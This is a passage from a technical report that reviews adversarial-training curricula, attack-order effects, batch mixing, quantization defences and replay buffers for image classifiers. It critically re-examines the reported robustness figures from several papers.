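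This method needs no preset schedule. As the model becomes more robust, PGD takes more steps to fool it, so the training images become harder. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of gradient calculations per image rose during training.

The table compares large networks of similar design on CIFAR-10, all tested at 8/255. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which targets the gap between class scores. All results date from 2020 or earlier.

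| Training method | PGD(20) | C&W | FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 45.80 | 46.80 | 56.10 | 87.30 |
| Curriculum by number of steps | 46.06 | 42.28 | 57.17 | 77.43 |
| Dynamic | 48.70 | 47.27 | 63.53 | 85.03 |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 46.13 | 46.82 | 65.52 | 89.34 |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 49.86 | 48.65 | 65.94 | 87.00 |

Dynamic training gained 2.9 points over standard training under PGD(20) but only 0.5 under C&W, so much of its advantage depends on the attack used for testing. Friendly training at the usual 8/255 was hardly more robust than standard training, although it was 2 points more accurate on clean images. It beat dynamic training only when Zhang and colleagues doubled its perturbation budget during training. The table doesn't include the other methods at that budget, so the gain may come from the larger budget. In separate tests on a ResNet-18,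 standard training broke down at budgets above about 15/255, while friendly training kept working.

Later comparisons of these methods need care. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) lists friendly training at 49.86% under PGD(20) and 53.51% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so the two figures probably belong to different models. The paper's own curriculum restricts which pixels matter, narrowing from the most important 90% to 50%, so the attacker's options shrink during training, the reverse of the usual order.

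### Budget warm-up

A simpler schedule raises the budget itself. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) that if the budget is large enough, a linear classifier can do no better than ignore the picture and always give the same output. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but a ResNet-18 trained with a large budget had similar trouble early in training, when its gradients were small and its weights stayed close to their random starting values. Starting with a small budget lets the network move away from those values before the budget grows.

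They tried a linear and a cosine schedule:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D}+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(d)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

Here d is the current epoch and D is the length of the warm-up. The program raises values below zero to zero and lowers values above the target budget to the target. For example, with ε_min = 0, ε_max = 10 levels and a target of 8, the linear schedule reaches the target 80% of the way through the warm-up and stays there.

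The gains were small. Under a self-tuning PGD attack with 100 steps, the ResNet-18's accuracy was 42.74% with a constant budget, 43.84% with the cosine schedule and 44.31% with the linear one. Liu and colleagues also restarted the schedule twice during training and combined the three models saved along the way. That raised accuracy to 50.27% with the linear schedule, but the same combination with a constant budget reached 49.71%, so nearly all of the improvement came from using three models. On VGG, the linear schedule raised accuracy on clean images from 71.75% to 76.44%, but it raised robust accuracy by less than half a point.

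The accuracies in these three studies are for finished models, so they measure final robustness but provide little information about retention. Wang and colleagues tested their final models at budgets below 8/255, but without scores from earlier in training, those results can't show whether resistance to weak attacks had declined. Friendly training provides some indirect evidence of retention. On average, PGD needed more steps to fool the model as training went on, whereas it should have needed fewer if the model had been losing its resistance to weak attacks.

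### Schedules tested in 2025 and 2026

The most thorough recent test is by Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*. They took networks that had already learned from large datasets without any attacks, and adversarially trained them on smaller tasks such as telling aircraft models apart. In epoch t, the budget is α(t) times its target, where

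$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

In a 50-epoch run with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network trains on clean images for about the first quarter of the epochs, with a gradually increasing attack budget for the next half, and with the full budget for the rest.

Sometimes a network learned the task only with the schedule. With a target of 4/255, a Swin transformer trained on the aircraft task at a fixed budget scored 7.70% on clean images and 4.80% under attack. With the schedule, it scored 73.80% and 32.00%. Ngnawé and colleagues tested six networks on five tasks. At 8/255, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy in 27 of the 30 cases (they count 28, but one of the three losses is by only 0.03 points). At 4/255, the fixed budget was better in nine cases.

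Networks that were already robust before fine-tuning had less need to start with weak attacks, and the schedule often made them less robust. On the aircraft task at 4/255, it lowered one such network's robust accuracy from 62.00% to 49.70%. The schedule seems to help mainly when a full-strength attack would otherwise prevent the network from learning the task.

Two of their controls are useful for designing a curriculum. Picking a random budget each epoch often failed, except on easier tasks, even though the network still saw many small budgets, so the order of the budgets mattered and not only their variety. Jumping straight from clean images to the full budget made accuracy collapse, and it did not recover unless the jump came early.

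Yet a jump of this kind worked well enough in Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025). *Ignition Phase* trained networks from scratch, using clean images for 20 epochs and PGD for the next 80. On CIFAR-10, this schedule scored 36.57% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.70% for PGD throughout and 34.61% for a curriculum that strengthened the attack in stages. In another of the paper's comparisons, the clean start scored 36.21% and PGD throughout 36.23%, so the robustness gain may be noise. The saving in training time, about 17%, is more certain. A clean phase that took up 60% of training lowered robustness by about 5 points.

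The results elsewhere are just as mixed:

- Ngnawé and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear warm-up helped vision transformers trained from scratch but did little for ResNets.
- *FrameShield* (2025), on spotting unusual events in video, reports no significant gain from raising the budget gradually.
- *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing a linear warm-up made training erratic and lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Its networks classify items by their links to other items.
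- *LipShiFT* (2025) includes a linear ramp as a routine part of training a vision transformer whose robustness can be proved.

Other recent work uses finer measures of difficulty than the budget. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) computes the attack roughly at first and exactly by the end, an approach similar to dynamic training. It reports similar accuracy to standard PGD training with much less computation. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives each picture its own budget, based on how confident the model is about it. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) compresses a training set into a few synthetic pictures. It ranks attacked pictures by how close they come to fooling the current model and puts most effort into the hardest. This conflicts with friendly training, although the two have different aims.

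The study by Ngnawé and colleagues comes closest of these to measuring retention. They report "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, which includes every budget used earlier in training. But they compute it only for finished models, so it cannot show a decline since an earlier stage. They also tracked clean accuracy throughout training, and it stayed high as the budget rose. The networks therefore kept most of what they had learned in the clean phase, but this does not show whether they stayed robust to earlier attacks.

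### When attackers choose the order

After deployment, a strong attack may arrive first, and the defender cannot put it off until the model is ready. Even if new attacks arrive from weak to strong, that order is not a curriculum, because the trainer did not choose it.

Zhou and Hua studied the order in which attacks arrive, and one of their experiments isolates the effect of attack strength. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at two budgets, in both orders, without protection against forgetting. The table shows accuracy (%) after training.

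| Training | Under the weak attack | Under the strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, then strong | 36.59 | 39.35 |
| Strong, then weak | 42.56 | 10.89 |
| Joint training | 37.03 | 36.57 |

Accuracy on the first attack was 36.59% when the weak attack came first and 10.89% when the strong attack came first. At first glance, learning attacks from weak to strong appears to cause far less forgetting.

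However, Zhou and Hua give budgets of 8/255 for the strong attack and 80/255 for the weak one, which are almost certainly swapped. As given, the network in the second row would be right 42.56% of the time when an attack may change each value by 80 levels, but only 10.89% when it may change them by 8. A working attack cannot do worse with a larger budget. Swapping the labels makes sense of the row, because the network trained last at 8/255, does reasonably well at that budget, and fails at the larger one.

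Even then, 80/255 is hard to believe. *SORA* (2026) trains CIFAR-10 models at various budgets, and the best score about 37% under PGD(10) at 12/255 and 27–29% at 16/255. Accuracy at 80/255 should be far lower, so a score of 39.35% suggests that small steps did limit the strong attack. The experiment probably compares a budget of 8/255 with one between 10/255 and 20/255.

Zhou and Hua suggest that the order matters so much because easy attacks are trivial to adapt to, so a model that meets one last is more likely to overfit and get stuck in a poor solution. A simpler explanation is that the budgets are nested, so training on the strong attack also trains the model against the weak one, while training on the weak attack gives no such protection against the strong one. Liu and colleagues prove that any linear classifier that withstands a large budget also withstands a smaller one, and the same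 logic applies to any model that resists every change within the larger budget.

The results mostly support this simpler account. When the strong attack came last, accuracy under the weak attack was within half a point of joint training, so replay could have recovered almost nothing. When the weak attack came last, accuracy under the strong one was almost 26 points below joint training. The network also showed no obvious sign of overfitting to the weak attack, since its test accuracy under that attack was 42.56%, higher than with joint training. Both attacks were PGD, not FGSM, which is notorious for the kind of overfitting that ruins robustness. Wang and colleagues likewise remark that models tend to be similarly weak against budgets larger than those they trained on, regardless of training method.

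The network that trained on the strong attack last scored 36.59% under the weak attack and 39.35% under the strong one. If the strong attack covers the weak one, the network should do at least as well under the weak attack. Overfitting to the weak attack cannot explain the discrepancy, because the network trained on that attack first, but a poorly tuned strong attack or ordinary variation between runs could explain it.

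As with the network trained on PGD and then FGSM, a useful control would be to train a new network on the weak attack alone and test it under the strong one. If it scores much higher than 11%, something about the order of the attacks did extra damage.

If coverage is the right explanation, ending with the strongest attack works only when that attack includes the others. A larger budget includes every smaller one in the same norm, but many attacks do not include one another. For example, ℓ2 attacks and StAdv, which shifts parts of the image, do not include each other, so training on either one last would not cover the other.

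## Combining a weak-to-strong schedule with practice on weaker attacks

In 2018, Cai and colleagues found that a classifier trained on PGD(9) may not resist PGD(6), even though, at a fixed budget, PGD(9) searches the same range of changes more finely. Their curriculum added PGD steps one at a time, and a network could lose nearly all of its accuracy against a step count it had handled well a few lessons earlier. They responded by keeping weaker attacks in every batch, and they tested the schedule and this remedy separately and together. The method has long been out of date as a defence, but the comparison is still useful because it shows how a network can keep its defences against every attack it trained on and still have almost no robustness.

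### Lessons and mixed batches

The curriculum consists of lessons numbered from 0 to K, and lesson l trains the network on PGD(l). Lesson 0 uses clean images and lesson 1 uses FGSM. The last lesson uses PGD(7) on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, or PGD(10) on SVHN, with a budget of 12/255. Within a lesson, the training program does the following:

1. Train for one epoch on PGD(l).
2. Attack a set of validation images, which play no part in training, with every strength from PGD(0) to PGD(l). Count the images that the network classifies correctly under all of them.
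3. If this count has not risen for ten epochs, go back to the weights that scored best and begin lesson l+1. Otherwise, repeat from step 1.

The score in step 2 is a union accuracy over l+1 attacks. Each lesson lasts at least ten epochs, so the eight lessons for CIFAR-10 take at least 80 epochs. Zhang and colleagues later complained that the method has no principled way to decide when to raise the difficulty. That seems a little harsh, since the ten-epoch rule depends on the network's progress, even if ten is an arbitrary number. A more serious weakness is that the rule tests the network only on attacks it has already trained on, so a network that resisted only those attacks would pass every lesson.

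On its own, the curriculum shortened training but did not make the network more robust. Cai and colleagues put this down partly to forgetting and added what they call batch mixing. In lesson l, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{i=0}^{l}\;\sum_{(x,y)} L\big(\theta,\,A_i(x),\,y\big)$$

where Aᵢ(x) is the image that PGD(i) makes from x against the current weights. Every strength has the same weight, 1/(l+1). With 200 images in a batch, lesson 7 has eight strengths and 25 images for each: 25 clean images, 25 altered by PGD(1), 25 by PGD(2), and so on up to 25 altered by PGD(7). In lesson 10 on SVHN, 200 does not divide evenly by 11, so the closest split gives nine of the strengths 18 images each and the other two 19.

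Batch mixing is what this report calls regenerated replay, because the program saves no adversarial examples and instead reruns each weaker attack on the current network. It also takes less computation than training on the strongest attack alone. In lesson 7, a mixed batch of 200 images needs 25 × (0+1+…+7) = 700 image gradients, while a full batch of PGD(7) images needs 7 × 200 = 1,400. But the newest attack supplies only an eighth of the mixed batch, and its share shrinks with every lesson.

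### The ablation on CIFAR-10

Cai and colleagues judged their networks by "empirical worst-case accuracy", which is union accuracy over a wide set of attacks, including PGD with 1 to 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and black-box attacks. Their released code stores the result for each image under each attack before adding them up, as union accuracy requires.

The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network. Quantization (last column) coarsely rounds the input before the network processes it.

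| Training | PGD(0) to PGD(7) | All attacks | All attacks, with quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD(7) throughout | 45.78 | 45.39 | 46.27 |
| Curriculum | 67.48 | 41.09 | 62.78 |
| Mixing, no curriculum | not given | 38.69 | 39.90 |
| Curriculum and mixing | 73.36 | 2.85 | 65.93 |

On the practised attacks, the curriculum beats ordinary adversarial training by almost 22 points, and mixing adds another six, but the second column of results reverses this ranking. If both columns describe the same images, about 96% of those that survived all eight practised attacks were misclassified under some other attack. The perturbation budget was the same throughout, so the other attacks differed only in how they searched for perturbations.

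Mixing trains the network to resist eight attacks. The network can do this by becoming hard to fool anywhere within the perturbation budget, or by learning to handle only the images those attacks produce. Neither training loss nor a retention score that covers only practised attacks distinguishes between the two, so a report limited to the first column would have described a robust network that forgot very little.

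Cai and colleagues used fixed steps of ε/k with no random start, which may have made the second route easier. With a budget of 8 levels, PGD(7) moves each colour value seven times by 8/7 of a level, so the total change can only be about ±1.1, ±3.4, ±5.7 or ±8 levels, unless a gradient is exactly zero or the value reaches black or white. PGD(8) gives 0, ±2, ±4, ±6 or ±8. A network could learn to recognise the patterns typical of a few step counts without learning much about the changes in between.

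Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits two other results. They trained a larger network, DenseNet-161, on SVHN with PGD(10) throughout, without a curriculum or mixing. It reached 88% accuracy under PGD(10) but 9% under PGD(50) and 5% under PGD(100), so overfitting to a step count does not require a schedule. In 2019, Wang and colleagues reran the curriculum on CIFAR-10 with a random starting point and a fixed step size of ε/4. Their small network scored 45.54% under PGD(10) and 40.12% under PGD(20), compared with 44.39% and 40.02% for ordinary adversarial training. Both networks lost only about five points when the attack doubled its steps. However, Wang and colleagues mention no batch mixing, so they may not have tested the combination that failed worst.

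Combining the curriculum with mixing did much worse than using either alone, which is still puzzling. According to Cai and colleagues, training on mixed batches from the start makes a network somewhat less resistant to weak attacks but more resistant to strong ones, while the combination makes it specialise in weak ones. The choice of saved weights may also matter. When the DenseNet overfitted to PGD(10), Cai and colleagues kept the weights with the best worst-case accuracy on validation images, which raised the final figure from below 5% to 40.38%. The ten-epoch rule instead keeps the weights that do best on practised attacks, so it would tend to favour an overfitted network over a more robust one.

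### What the SVHN network forgot

A ResNet-50 that followed the curriculum on SVHN without mixing showed the clearest forgetting. By the end of lesson 7, its accuracy had risen to nearly 100% under both PGD(6) and PGD(7). During lesson 9, its accuracy fell below 10% under PGD(6) and dropped sharply under PGD(7).

This meets the definition of forgetting used here, provided that Cai and colleagues reran PGD(6) on the updated network. It is less clear what the network had learned by lesson 7, because an accuracy of nearly 100% is suspiciously high for a budget of 12/255. An undefended ResNet-50 scored 95.66% on clean SVHN test images, and a working attack should not raise accuracy above the clean level, since it can leave any image unchanged. Either PGD(7) was making some test images easier to classify, or the figure is for training images and is weak evidence of robustness.

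The drop itself supports the same conclusion. If the network had resisted every change of up to 12 levels after lesson 7, it would have had little to learn from PGD(8) or PGD(9), which use the same budget. It is not obvious why training on them would then have changed it so much that PGD(6) defeated it. By the end of the curriculum, accuracy was 10.72% over the practised attacks and 0.00% over the full set. Mixing raised accuracy over the practised attacks to 79.02%, but over the full set to only 0.43%.

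So the network did forget something, but probably a response to images from particular step counts rather than a general defence. Mixing preserved that response. The failure resembles catastrophic overfitting, except that it involves multi-step attacks. A missing test that could settle the question is to run PGD(50), or PGD(7) from a random starting point, against the weights saved after lesson 7. If accuracy were already close to zero, the network had not learned a general defence by then.

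The SVHN baseline, a ResNet-50 trained on PGD(10) throughout, scored 19.59% on the practised attacks, on the full set, and again with quantization. Cai and colleagues noticed that its training accuracy had stalled and suggested that the network was too small. But 5,099 of the 26,032 SVHN test images, also 19.59%, show the digit 1, so the network had almost certainly collapsed into answering "1" every time. Beating it by 56 points is therefore weak evidence for the curriculum, and the DenseNet's 40.38% is a better reference.

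### Why quantization appeared to help

Cai and colleagues attributed the collapse under stronger attacks to a failure to generalise, and they tried to prevent it by rounding the input. Their quantizer reduces each colour value to four bits, or 16 possible values. This limits an attack to a finite number of images, instead of the infinitely many available when it works with real numbers. They argued that strong and weak attacks would then often produce the same image.

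Rounding an image's colour values limits an attack to a finite set of images, but that set can be enormous. One common method rounds each value to a multiple of 17, from 0 to 255. An attack with a budget of 8 levels can then choose between two rounded values for nearly every colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so there are roughly 2^3072 possible images, a number with more than 900 digits. Rounding can also enlarge a change. A value of 127 rounds to 119, but the attacker can raise it by one level to 128, which rounds to 136. The network then receives a change of 17 levels, more than twice the budget.

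A simpler explanation for the large gains in the table may be that rounding interfered with the attacks. A quantizer is flat almost everywhere and jumps between its steps, so its gradient is zero or undefined and PGD can't use it. An attacker can compute the gradient on the network without the quantizer, but rounding may then remove much of a finely tuned change. Cai and colleagues describe no attack that accounted for the quantizer.

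Their SVHN results suggest that this matters. The network trained with the curriculum alone withstood the practised attacks on 10.72% of images, but with quantization it withstood all attacks on 62.39%. They describe quantization as a test-time step, so the weights were presumably the same in both cases. Rounding the test images cannot have restored a forgotten defence, so it must have changed the perturbations that reached the network.

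Cai and colleagues included black-box attacks, which need no gradient through the quantizer. But these are often much weaker than white-box attacks, as transfer tests by Mądry and colleagues showed. A score of 65.93% could therefore reflect weak attacks as much as a robust network.

### Attacks that take the quantizer into account

A method for attacking such defences already existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, presented backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the real quantizer when it computes the network's answer, but replaces it with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used this replacement for a colour value x:

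$$g(x)=\frac{\sum_{t} c_t\,e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}}{\sum_{t} e^{-\alpha|x-c_t|}}$$

The c_t are the allowed values, so g is a weighted average of them in which nearby values count most. A large α makes g almost identical to the quantizer, and a small α makes g smoother, which gives the attack a useful slope.

Chen and colleagues applied the attack to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 40 steps and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 45.50% without quantization and 47.11% with 16 values per colour. Further adversarial training on quantized images raised it to 47.18%. These gains of less than 2 points are similar to the 0.88 points that Cai and colleagues found for ordinary adversarial training, and far below the 63 points they found for the curriculum with mixing.

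Rounding did little for a network with no robustness of its own. When Chen and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of only 2 levels, rounding to 16 values raised its accuracy from 4.20% to 6.72%. They explain that photographs contain colour values of every size, so many lie close to a rounding boundary and a tiny change can push them across. MNIST is an exception because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding to two values raised an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 0.00% to 75.39% under an attack with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range. Chen and colleagues conclude that, except on very simple datasets, rounding is unlikely to protect a network that lacks robustness. The network that Cai and colleagues trained with curriculum and mixing, at 2.85%, seems to be such a case.

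Other tests gave similar results. Athalye and colleagues examined thermometer encoding, a more elaborate way of making inputs discrete, and found that adversarial training did worse with it than without it. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) ran BPDA against six earlier defences that alter the input. After 50 rounds, the network's accuracy was below 5% with five of the six, including reduced colour depth.

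Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *SAT*, come closest to evaluating the full method. They report that it suffers from gradient obfuscation, meaning that it makes the gradients used by the attack misleading instead of removing the adversarial examples, and they left it out of their comparison. They give no accuracy for it, so there is no corrected figure to replace 65.93%.

Even so, the original figure should not count as a measurement of robustness. If it were accurate, a 2018 ResNet-50 trained without extra data would score about 15 points higher than an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 does under AutoAttack. Cai and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result, 69.27% with a DenseNet, would be less than five points behind the RobustBench leader of April 2026, which trained on far more data. The quantized network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from a few percent to near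 what ordinary adversarial training achieves, and the evidence from Chen and colleagues makes the lower end more likely.

### What later work kept

Later researchers kept the weak-to-strong order and mostly dropped the rest. Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the step count with other measures of difficulty. Sitawarin and colleagues limit how far the network's probability for the most probable wrong class can exceed its probability for the true class. PGD stops perturbing an image once the difference exceeds λ, which rises from 0 to 1 during training. At λ = 1 the limit has no effect, so the last stage is ordinary adversarial training.

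They tested their networks with AutoAttack and found far smaller gains than Cai and colleagues reported. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a large network reached 50.75% robust accuracy with the curriculum, against 49.72% with ordinary adversarial training. A smaller network had slightly lower robust accuracy with the curriculum (44.54% against 45.19%), but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher. The curriculum helped most when the task was hard. On ImageNette at 16/255, it raised robust accuracy from 28.00% to 31.25% and clean accuracy from 49.10% to 72.20%.

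That matches the more modest reputation curricula had by then. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* credits them with improving accuracy on clean images and shortening training while preserving robustness. Training is shorter because the early stages use fewer PGD steps, as Cai and colleagues had done.

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of practising on earlier attacks to object detection, citing the 2018 curriculum as a forerunner of their experiment. They used YOLOv10, a network that locates objects in photographs, and attacked it with patches, which are patterns placed over a person to stop the network from detecting them. In each of five rounds, they designed new patches against the latest detector and then trained a detector to resist them. Some detectors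 trained only on the newest patches, and others on all the patches so far.

When each round of training used three new patches and no earlier ones, each new detector did worse than its predecessor against the patches that the predecessor had trained on. Including the earlier patches removed this pattern. This benefit counts as protection against forgetting only if each detector started from the previous one's weights, because a detector trained from scratch would never have learned the earlier patches. The tests on earlier rounds also used patches designed against older detectors, so they don't show how well the latest detector would resist patches redesigned to attack it. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to defend a detector efficiently against such patches.

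## Replaying stored adversarial examples

Bayer and colleagues replayed stored patches. They designed each patch against an earlier detector and reused it unchanged, whereas Cai and colleagues reran every weaker attack on the current network. Replaying stored examples takes less computation, and it works even when a defender has only samples of an attack, not its code. But the examples stay the same while the model changes, and anyone who can alter the store can influence all later training.

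### What a buffer holds and how it is filled

The simplest buffer holds attacked images with their correct labels, and the training program mixes them into later batches. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) describes two alternatives, examples produced by a generative model and class prototypes. A prototype is a compressed record of a class, usually an average of features, which are the numbers a network computes from an image just before its last layer turns them into class scores. A buffer can also hold the old model's outputs.

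| Stored item | How later training uses it | What can go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image and label | As an ordinary training image | The attack, which was fitted to older weights |
| Old model's outputs | As a target for the new model's outputs | The old model's judgement, including its mistakes |
| Feature average | To train the last layer only | The features, if earlier layers change |

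Reservoir sampling keeps a random subset of examples when a buffer is too small to hold them all. Once a buffer with K places is full, the n-th example enters with probability K/n and replaces a random entry, so every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. After five stages of 1,000 images each, a buffer with 1,000 places would hold about 200 from each stage.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) lists several other selection rules. Class-balanced sampling reserves room for each class so that common classes do not crowd out rare ones. Herding picks a set of examples whose average features are close to the class average. Maximally interfered retrieval picks, at replay time, the stored examples whose loss the next update would raise most. Some defences for language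 models weight stored prompts by how close they come to succeeding.

### How stored attacks lose strength

A saved photograph of a cat remains a fair example of a cat however the model changes. An adversarial example is different, because the attack chose its changes to suit particular weights. The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues shows how quickly this fit can disappear. There, FGSM changes the output by εmn, where m is the average size of the n weights. Suppose later training reverses the sign of a fraction q of the weights but leaves their sizes alone. The stored shift now helps the model on those inputs, so its total effect is

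$$\varepsilon m n\,(1-2q)$$

If a quarter of the signs have changed, the stored example has half its original strength, and if half have changed, it has none. Training on it would then teach the model little, because the model already classifies it easily, even though a fresh FGSM attack would still change the output by εmn.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, measured a similar loss of strength with Android malware. Their attack adds code from harmless apps to a malicious one until a detector accepts it. Of the apps altered against one detector, 59.4% got past another of the same design that was trained on different apps. When they instead ran the attack's learned strategy against the second detector, 96.6% of the malware got through. Across all 1,764 pairings of detectors, many with different designs, the figures were 43.3% and 78.8% respectively.

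Part of this gap comes from the number of attempts. The prepared apps had one attempt each, while the renewed attack had up to twenty, although on average it did better than the prepared apps within three. The detectors were also trained separately, so successive versions of one model would probably differ less.

Old examples are still worth keeping if attackers reuse them. A spammer or malware author can send the same file again, and the detector should still recognise it. But a model that resists the saved files may not resist a fresh run of the attack that made them.

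### Sustainable Self-Evolution Adversarial Training

A buffer of attacked images is at the centre of a method by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and then on one attack at a time, with 1,000 attacked images per stage. At the end of each stage, the program chooses what to keep:

1. Pool the current buffer with the new attacked images.
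2. Make several altered copies of each image by changing its colours, slanting it or cutting out a patch.
3. Classify the copies and compute an uncertainty score from how much the answers differ.
4. Sort the pool by this score and take images at even intervals until the buffer is full.

The score is

$$r(x)=1-\frac{1}{M}\max_c Q_c$$

where M is the number of copies and Q_c is the number that the model assigns to class c. If the model calls eight of ten copies a cat and two a dog, r is 0.2. The aim of even spacing is to keep typical images, which score low, together with images near a class boundary, which score high. However, the formula measures agreement and not accuracy. A cat that the model calls a dog all ten times has a score of zero and counts as a typical image.

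The buffer holds 1,000 images, the number each attack stage supplies. From the first attack onwards, the pool contains 2,000 images and the program keeps every second one in the sorted list, which removes about half of the older images at each stage. During training on the fifth attack, the buffer would hold about 500 images from the fourth attack, 250 from the third, 125 from the second, and 60 each from the first attack and the clean images. Reservoir sampling would represent the stages far more evenly. Saving every image would also have been easy, since 5,000 CIFAR-10 images take up about 15 megabytes.

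The method's other component is a penalty for departing from the previous model. Let h be a model's class probabilities after sharpening, and let A₁ and A₂ be two random alterations of the same image, such as a crop or a flip. The loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\big[L_{\text{adv}}(A_1(x))+L_{\text{adv}}(A_2(x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(h_{\theta_{t-1}}(A_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\|\,h_{\theta_t}(A_2(x)+\delta_2)\big)$$

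JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. In the full method, this penalty applies only to images from the buffer. The formula also adds new noise, δ₁ and δ₂, chosen to attack the current weights. If the experiments followed the formula exactly, the method partly regenerates its attacks, and a stored image could end up twice the usual perturbation budget away from the original.

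### What the ablation supports

The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 after training on a sequence of attacks. The first row comes from the main comparison, which used a slightly different set of five attacks from the other rows. The rows are roughly comparable because the full method scored almost the same in the main comparison (76.4% under attack and 81.9% on clean images).

| Training | Average over five attacks | Clean images |
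|---|---|---|
| New attacks only | 71.7 | 60.5 |
| With consistency penalty | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| With replay | 74.7 | 82.0 |
| With both | 76.4 | 82.9 |

The unprotected network had mainly lost accuracy on clean images, and either remedy restored about 20 points of it. Accuracy under attack rose much less, by about 3 points with replay and 5 with both remedies together. There was little to recover, because the unprotected network still scored between 68% and 73% under every attack in the main comparison. Those attacks are mostly variants of FGSM and PGD with the same budget, so training on one probably helps against the others.

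The ablation compares the buffer with no buffer, so it shows that replay helps but doesn't show that the sorting rule contributes. A buffer of 1,000 randomly chosen images would be the natural control.

The robustness figures are less convincing because they all come from black-box tests, which are often lenient. A ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training scored 78.04% under PGD in the same comparison, whereas Pan's adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored about 50% under AutoAttack. The full replay method scored 78.35% under PGD, hardly better than ordinary adversarial training.

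Wang, Ye and colleagues also raised the perturbation budget, which should have sharply reduced accuracy:

| Budget | FGSM | PGD(20) | PGD(50) | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 83.1 |
| 16/255 | 73.8 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 81.6 |
| 32/255 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 81.2 |

Quadrupling the budget lowered accuracy under attack by at most 3.6 points. Small steps might explain the large-budget results of Zhou and Hua, but they can't explain this one, because FGSM uses the whole budget in one step and twenty steps of 2 levels are enough to move a colour value by 32. The changing clean accuracy suggests that a separate network was trained for each budget, which would help somewhat. But the best of the CIFAR-10 models in *SORA*, also trained for larger budgets, reached only 27–29% under PGD(10) at 16/255. More likely, attacks made against other weights transferred badly, and making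 them larger did not improve their direction.

The strangest result comes from the largest setting in an experiment on the amount of training data, where the network scored about 92% under all five attacks but only 78.80% on clean images. As with the suspiciously high SVHN scores of Cai and colleagues, accuracy above the clean level means that the attacks made the images easier to classify. The unprotected network in the ablation also scored higher under attack (about 72%) than on clean images (60.5%).

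The attacks may have revealed the correct labels. An attack uses an image's true label to decide how to change it. For example, it alters a picture of a cat so that the source model is less likely to classify it as a cat. If the same source model guides every attack, these changes may form a recognisable pattern for each class. A network trained on thousands of such images could learn these patterns, which would help it classify test images attacked in the same way but not clean ones.

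This would explain why training on more attacked images raised accuracy under attack from about 73% to 92%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.50% to 78.80%. It would also explain why larger budgets lowered accuracy so little, since a larger change makes the pattern clearer. Overlap between the training and test photographs could also explain the results, but a network that had memorised the photographs should have done better on the clean versions too.

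White-box PGD against the final weights would test whether the network relies on patterns left by attacks on another model. If it does, its accuracy under this attack should fall sharply. Until someone runs that test, the recovery of clean accuracy is the most reliable of these results, because it does not depend on the strength of any attack.

A later test of the same method gave more normal results, with accuracy falling as the attack budget grew. In 2025, Wang, Wang and Qian, who had all worked on the original, ran it on ImageNet with a vision transformer, starting with PGD at 16/255 and ending with PGD at 8/255. Accuracy was 46–50% at the smaller budget and 22–26% at the larger one. Forgetting may account for part of the gap, because the network had trained on the larger budget first. Their paper also proposes a new method that stores feature statistics instead of images.

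### Storing feature averages

*Continual Adversarial Defense*, by Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), also uses feature averages as its memory. The results here come from the 2025 revision. The system leaves the original classifier (the target model) unchanged and adds a second network (the defence model) to handle attacked images. A small third network sets the weight given to each model's answer for each input.

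The defence model first learns from a full set of PGD images. Wang, Ling and colleagues then freeze its feature extractor, meaning every layer except the last. Each new attack supplies ten examples per class, and the system adapts as follows:

1. Discard any examples that the model already classifies correctly.
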